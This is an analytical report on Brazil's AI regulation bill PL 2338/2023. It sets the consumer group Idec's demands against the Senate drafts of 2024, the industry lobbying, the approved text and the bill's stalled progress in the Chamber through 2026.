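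Idec regarded this as permission for autonomous weapons. It argued that they are risky even under human supervision, especially if used against Brazilian citizens, and that the draft had not covered the subject in enough depth. It proposed reducing the prohibition to the words "autonomous weapons systems", keeping the definition and deleting all the qualifiers and conditions.

The campaign's submission proposed the same cut to the prohibition and gave more reasons. Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies argued that machines cannot understand the value of human life or make complex ethical choices, so no one should delegate life-and-death decisions to them. They feared that the draft would allow the police to use such weapons inside Brazil. They also noted that the Constitution commits the country to peace and the peaceful settlement of conflicts. They wanted any detailed rules to go into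 a separate law after a wider public debate.

The approved article 13 prohibits AI "in autonomous weapons systems", without qualifiers. Article 4 now contains the definition Idec wanted to keep, and the conditions for permitted weapons have been removed. In its wording, this is Idec's clearest success among the prohibitions, but Idec cannot claim sole credit because the campaign had asked for the same thing.

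But article 1 excludes systems developed and used "solely and exclusively" for national defence from the whole law, so the ban does not cover an autonomous weapon that the armed forces develop and use only to defend the country. The April draft already contained a defence exclusion. The campaign pointed out that the exclusion was inconsistent with rules permitting autonomous weapons, but Idec did not mention the exclusion or ask the Senate to remove it.

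The ban still applies to the police, private security companies and anyone else outside national defence. It probably also covers weapons designed for both military and police use, because they would not serve defence exclusively. If soldiers used an autonomous weapon in a policing operation, whether the ban applied would depend on how the courts interpret "national defence", which the bill's list of definitions does not include.

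This largely addresses Idec's fear that someone would use these weapons against Brazilian citizens. It does not achieve the proposal's broader aim of effectively preventing their use anywhere in Brazil. The change may even have removed a limit on military use. The April conditions referred to military objectives and humanitarian law, so someone could have argued that they bound the armed forces despite the defence exclusion. The approved text contains no such conditions, and military autonomous weapons are now outside the bill.

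## Industry pressure, the final draft and the Senate vote

Idec wrote its demands in May 2024, in response to the April draft. The change it attacked most came in the draft of 28 November, after business groups had spent much of the year pressing for a lighter law. Idec said that with each version, the bill lost rights and gained support from large technology companies. The committee's transcripts support the claim about lost rights much better than the claim about company support.

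### The July draft and the postponed vote

ABES and other groups had objected to the bill's pace as early as November 2023, in the *Carta aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial* (2023). By July 2024 the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), which Gomes had thanked in April for its help, was also criticising the text.

Gomes presented his revised substitute on 4 July. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024), he rejected dozens of amendments, including several that would have reduced public scrutiny of algorithmic impact assessments. He argued that a risk-based law needs some public scrutiny to be compatible with rights. But in rejecting other amendments on the rights of affected people, he said his text had already slimmed down their basic rights and put heavier duties on high-risk systems. Gomes presented this as progress, but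 Idec had complained about something close to it in May.

The July draft's high-risk list also no longer included systems that assess how much debt a person can take on. The change came from an amendment by Viana, the committee's chair. Gomes had partly accepted the amendment in June but had not fully adjusted the text. Idec, by contrast, had asked the Senate to add credit scoring to the list. Credit scoring is not identical to assessing debt capacity, but lenders use both to decide whom to lend to.

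The committee was due to vote on 9 July, but Viana announced at the meeting that it would not. Senator Izalci Lucas had brought a CNI report and said the bill would make innovation harder, a concern he also attributed to other associations, including the technology association Brasscom. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *21ª* (2024), Viana replied with irritation that CNI had presented ten points and the committee had met nine, but the tenth had become a controversy. Gomes made the same complaint about an institution he did not name.

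The news outlet Brasil de Fato blamed the failed vote on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and on resistance from the right. The transcript suggests both mattered. Lucas spoke about start-ups and competitiveness, while Senator Marcos Rogério was more concerned about the provisions on disinformation. Viana accused some of the bill's critics of raising fears of censorship to make money on social media.

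Civil society groups also had complaints. In August, Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) cited an open letter on AI regulation by Coalizão Direitos na Rede. It also quoted a criticism that the committee had announced a hearing only in the week it took place and had not been open about how it chose the speakers. Ação Educativa thought the missed vote put the draft's already timid rules on public participation at risk.

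### The draft of 28 November

The committee met only once between July and late November, for a hearing on self-regulation and good practice (Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024) gives the agenda). When Gomes presented his next draft on 28 November, he accepted, in full or in part, several amendments he had rejected in July. The transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024), records these changes among others:

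- Companies no longer had to have a designated officer for AI governance.
- Large scale no longer counted as a criterion for high risk.
- Research, testing and development before a system's release fell outside the law, except for tests in real conditions.

Gomes gave a weak reason for dropping the criterion of scale. He said that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy burden. But earlier in the same speech he had described the criterion as the scale of a system's use, and the amount of training data is a poor guide to how many people a system affects.

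Gomes thanked more than 30 contributors to the text that day, including Idec, Brasscom, the banking federation Febraban and Coalizão Direitos na Rede. His thanks do not show that Idec approved of the result.

### Preliminary assessment becomes optional

The most important change was to the preliminary assessment, which determines a system's risk category. Earlier drafts required every AI system to undergo it before release, according to BNamericas. The new draft made it optional for all but generative and general-purpose systems.

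Gomes linked the change to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli, which he accepted in part. He said a voluntary practice with incentives would encourage companies to manage risks actively instead of merely complying with a rule. A week later, he said he had made the rules on assessments considerably more flexible out of respect for economic freedom.

The change to the assessment did not alter the duties for high-risk systems. A company that skips the assessment must still carry out an impact assessment if its system is high risk. But the regulator loses an early and simple way to find out which systems are high risk. Under the earlier drafts, it could have asked any company how it had classified its system, and a company with no answer would have broken the law, even if no one had been harmed. Under the new text, the regulator must first work out for itself that a system is probably high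 risk.

Suppose a company sells software that decides who gets access to an essential private service, a use on the high-risk list. If the company never checks the list, it may release the software without an impact assessment, and the software is unlikely to appear in the bill's public database of high-risk systems. A person the software turns away has a right to an explanation and to human review, but to use these rights may first have to argue with the company that the system is high risk. The regulator may learn of the problem only through such complaints.

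Skipping the preliminary assessment saves developers work, especially those with many harmless systems. If a company has 200 simple AI tools and each assessment takes four hours, it saves 800 hours, or 20 weeks of one employee's time. A company with one high-risk system saves little, because the impact assessment is far more work than the preliminary one, but the company avoids creating a document that a regulator or court could later use against it.

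The incentives may not solve this problem, because the more a company suspects its system is high-risk, the less reason it has to volunteer for an assessment. A very short mandatory form for ordinary systems would have been a better compromise, since it would have kept the record at a much lower cost.

### Idec's verdict

Shortly before the committee voted, BNamericas reported Idec's view that the final version "drastically reduces" safeguards against the negative effects of AI. Idec criticised the reliance on self-assessment and the removal of the prior assessment, which it said made it harder to supervise systems and prevent damage. It also said that gaps in the text would make it difficult to hold anyone accountable when AI is used to produce and spread child sexual exploitation material.

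Idec was right that the Senate had weakened supervision before harm occurs, but "drastically" is arguable. The preliminary check that the Senate made optional was already a self-assessment, so a careless or dishonest company could have misclassified its system under the old rule too. Impact assessments remained mandatory for high-risk systems, as did the preliminary check for the generative systems that caused much of the public concern.

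The criticism about child sexual exploitation material was well founded, because the approved ban depends on a system's purpose and so does not cover a recommendation algorithm that spreads such material without being designed to. On 5 December Gomes also rejected an amendment that would have classified large-scale content distribution as high risk on internet services that minors can use. He argued that the prohibited list, which contains this ban, already protected children.

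### The deal of 5 December and the two votes

Viana had scheduled the committee's vote for 3 December, but the committee voted on 5 December. According to Brasil de Fato, an agreement between the government and the opposition made the vote possible. The main dispute was over "information integrity", the draft's term for the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information.

According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), Gomes made several concessions. He took the algorithms that select and recommend content on internet services off the high-risk list. He removed risks to information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process from the criteria that regulators may use to extend that list. He also deleted article 31, which applied information integrity to generative AI, and added an article to keep the law from being read as a restriction on free expression.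 He kept the references to information integrity in article 42, on reporting serious incidents, and in the bill's general principles.

Marcos Rogério, who had proposed several of these changes, asked who would decide what information is reliable, and warned of a "ministry of truth". Humberto Costa, a senator from the governing Workers' Party, had defended information integrity earlier in the meeting. He said the bill dealt with those who produce AI systems, not with people who spread false news. In his view, someone who pays for an AI-written article should be able to trust what it says. Costa's argument holds for article 31, but not for recommendation algorithms, because their function is to distribute content.

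The change to the high-risk list matters more to consumers than the dispute over terminology. Companies that run social media feeds no longer have to assess the feeds' effects as high-risk AI, and users have no right under article 6 to an explanation of what the feeds show them. Regulators could still add feeds to the list, but they would have to rely on criteria such as discrimination or harm to vulnerable groups.

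The committee approved the text by a symbolic vote, in which senators do not record individual positions. Costa and Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said they might reopen parts of the deal on the floor. The Workers' Party and Progressistas each requested a separate floor vote on an amendment, according to Senado Federal, but the Senate accepted no floor amendments. On 10 December it approved the bill by another symbolic vote, with three senators recorded against.

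### Testing Idec's charge

Idec claimed that each new version removed more rights while the support of large technology companies grew. The record from July onwards largely confirms the first claim. Gomes removed debt assessment from the high-risk list in July, made the preliminary assessment optional in November and excluded content feeds in December. On 5 December he said he had partly accepted a group of amendments to remove excessive requirements for impact assessments. He had rejected several of these amendments in July.

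The later drafts also kept or strengthened some protections. In July Gomes gave a new council the task of studying, with the Ministry of Labour, how AI affects workers, and he refused to limit people's right to petition the authorities. The December text prohibits autonomous weapons without the qualifiers in the April draft. Many of the lost provisions were duties on companies rather than rights in the strict sense, although people often need those duties to exercise their rights.

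The claim about growing support is only partly right. Febraban backed the final version as an adequate way to protect rights and encourage technology. On 5 December Gomes listed Fiesp, the federation of industries in São Paulo, among the text's supporters. He said CNI had made recommendations but had indicated that it agreed with the text, which means CNI had moved closer to the bill since July. But these organisations represent banks and manufacturers, and Brasil de Fato reported the same week that Google and Meta were resisting the bill.

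Software companies were also still opposed. Brasscom's open letter of 3 December, *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), concerns the bill's copyright rules. The signatories feared that having to pay for content and disclose training data would make it unfeasible to train AI commercially in Brazil. BNamericas reports that ABES signed the letter with 13 other associations, but ABES counts 13 signatories in all.

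A day earlier, ABES had published a longer list of objections. It complained that senators had only three working days to study the new draft, and asked for specific changes. Gomes met some of these requests on 5 December:

| ABES's request | Result on 5 December |
|---|---|
| Take content feeds off the high-risk list | Accepted |
| Delete article 15, which lets regulators extend the list | Article kept, without information integrity as a criterion |
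| Remove the wording on information integrity from articles 31 and 42 | Article 31 deleted, wording in article 42 kept |
| Limit the special duties for generative and general-purpose AI to high-risk uses | Not accepted |
| Move copyright to a separate bill | Chapter kept, with changes |

These matches do not prove that ABES caused the changes, because Gomes might have removed the same passages even if ABES had published nothing. Marcos Rogério had objected to the provisions on disinformation since July, and Gomes needed the opposition's agreement to pass the bill without a recorded vote.

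The evidence of influence is stronger for CNI. Viana and Gomes both said that the committee had met nine of an organisation's ten points, and Viana was answering a senator who had just cited CNI. This is direct testimony that an industry body's requests shaped the text. But neither of them listed the points, so their statements don't show how many reduced consumer protection and how many only corrected unclear wording.

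Idec attacked the change to the preliminary assessment most. The transcripts show only that Gomes credited this change to Gabrilli's amendment. It suited companies, and Gomes's appeal to economic freedom resembles their arguments, but neither he nor Gabrilli is on record as having made the change at a company's request.

Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, shared much of Idec's concern but reached a different conclusion. In Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), published on 3 December, it supported the November text as a balance between innovation and rights, despite setbacks for workers. It also accused powerful industries, including large technology companies, of trying to dilute the bill in three ways:

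- They wanted to delete the copyright chapter, which survived with changes.
- They wanted to free more stages of development from impact assessment. Gomes had already widened this exemption in November, but he rejected a further extension.
- They wanted to remove the rule on algorithms that manage people's attention online, and Gomes removed it two days later.

This note casts doubt on Idec's charge. If large technology companies were still fighting to change the November text, they were hardly its growing base of support. On 5 December, Gomes named Coalizão Direitos na Rede among the text's supporters, although the coalition had warned of setbacks in the bill less than a week before. Idec was not on his list, but Gomes presented it as only a selection. It would be fairer to say that Gomes won over banks and much of industry partly by reducing companies' duties, while the technology companies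 kept asking for further reductions.

### The bill in the Chamber

In July 2024 Gomes had warned his colleagues that it was useless to send a bill to the Chamber without a minimum of agreement, because several of the Senate's bills were already stuck there. His own bill has also been held up there. The Chamber gave it to a special committee, which held hearings in 2025. Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the committee its proposals on rights and risk categories in August and asked for a meeting. According to a summary by Data Privacy Brasil (2025), much was still undecided that October, including the definition of AI, the levels of risk, payment for copyrighted works and whether to create a new regulator or strengthen existing ones.

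On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote. He said that deputies were still drafting the text and that progress depended on first holding talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Any changes would send the bill back to the Senate, so an early agreement could prevent another long dispute.

Two weeks later, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a different bill, on consumers' rights relating to AI. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it requires transparency and audits against algorithmic discrimination, and gives people the right to have automated decisions reviewed by a human and their data deleted. The bill overlaps with much of what Idec had wanted from PL 2338/2023, but committee approval does not make it law.

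The main bill was still pending in late August 2026, during the election campaign and more than 20 months after the Senate's vote. On 25 August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur.
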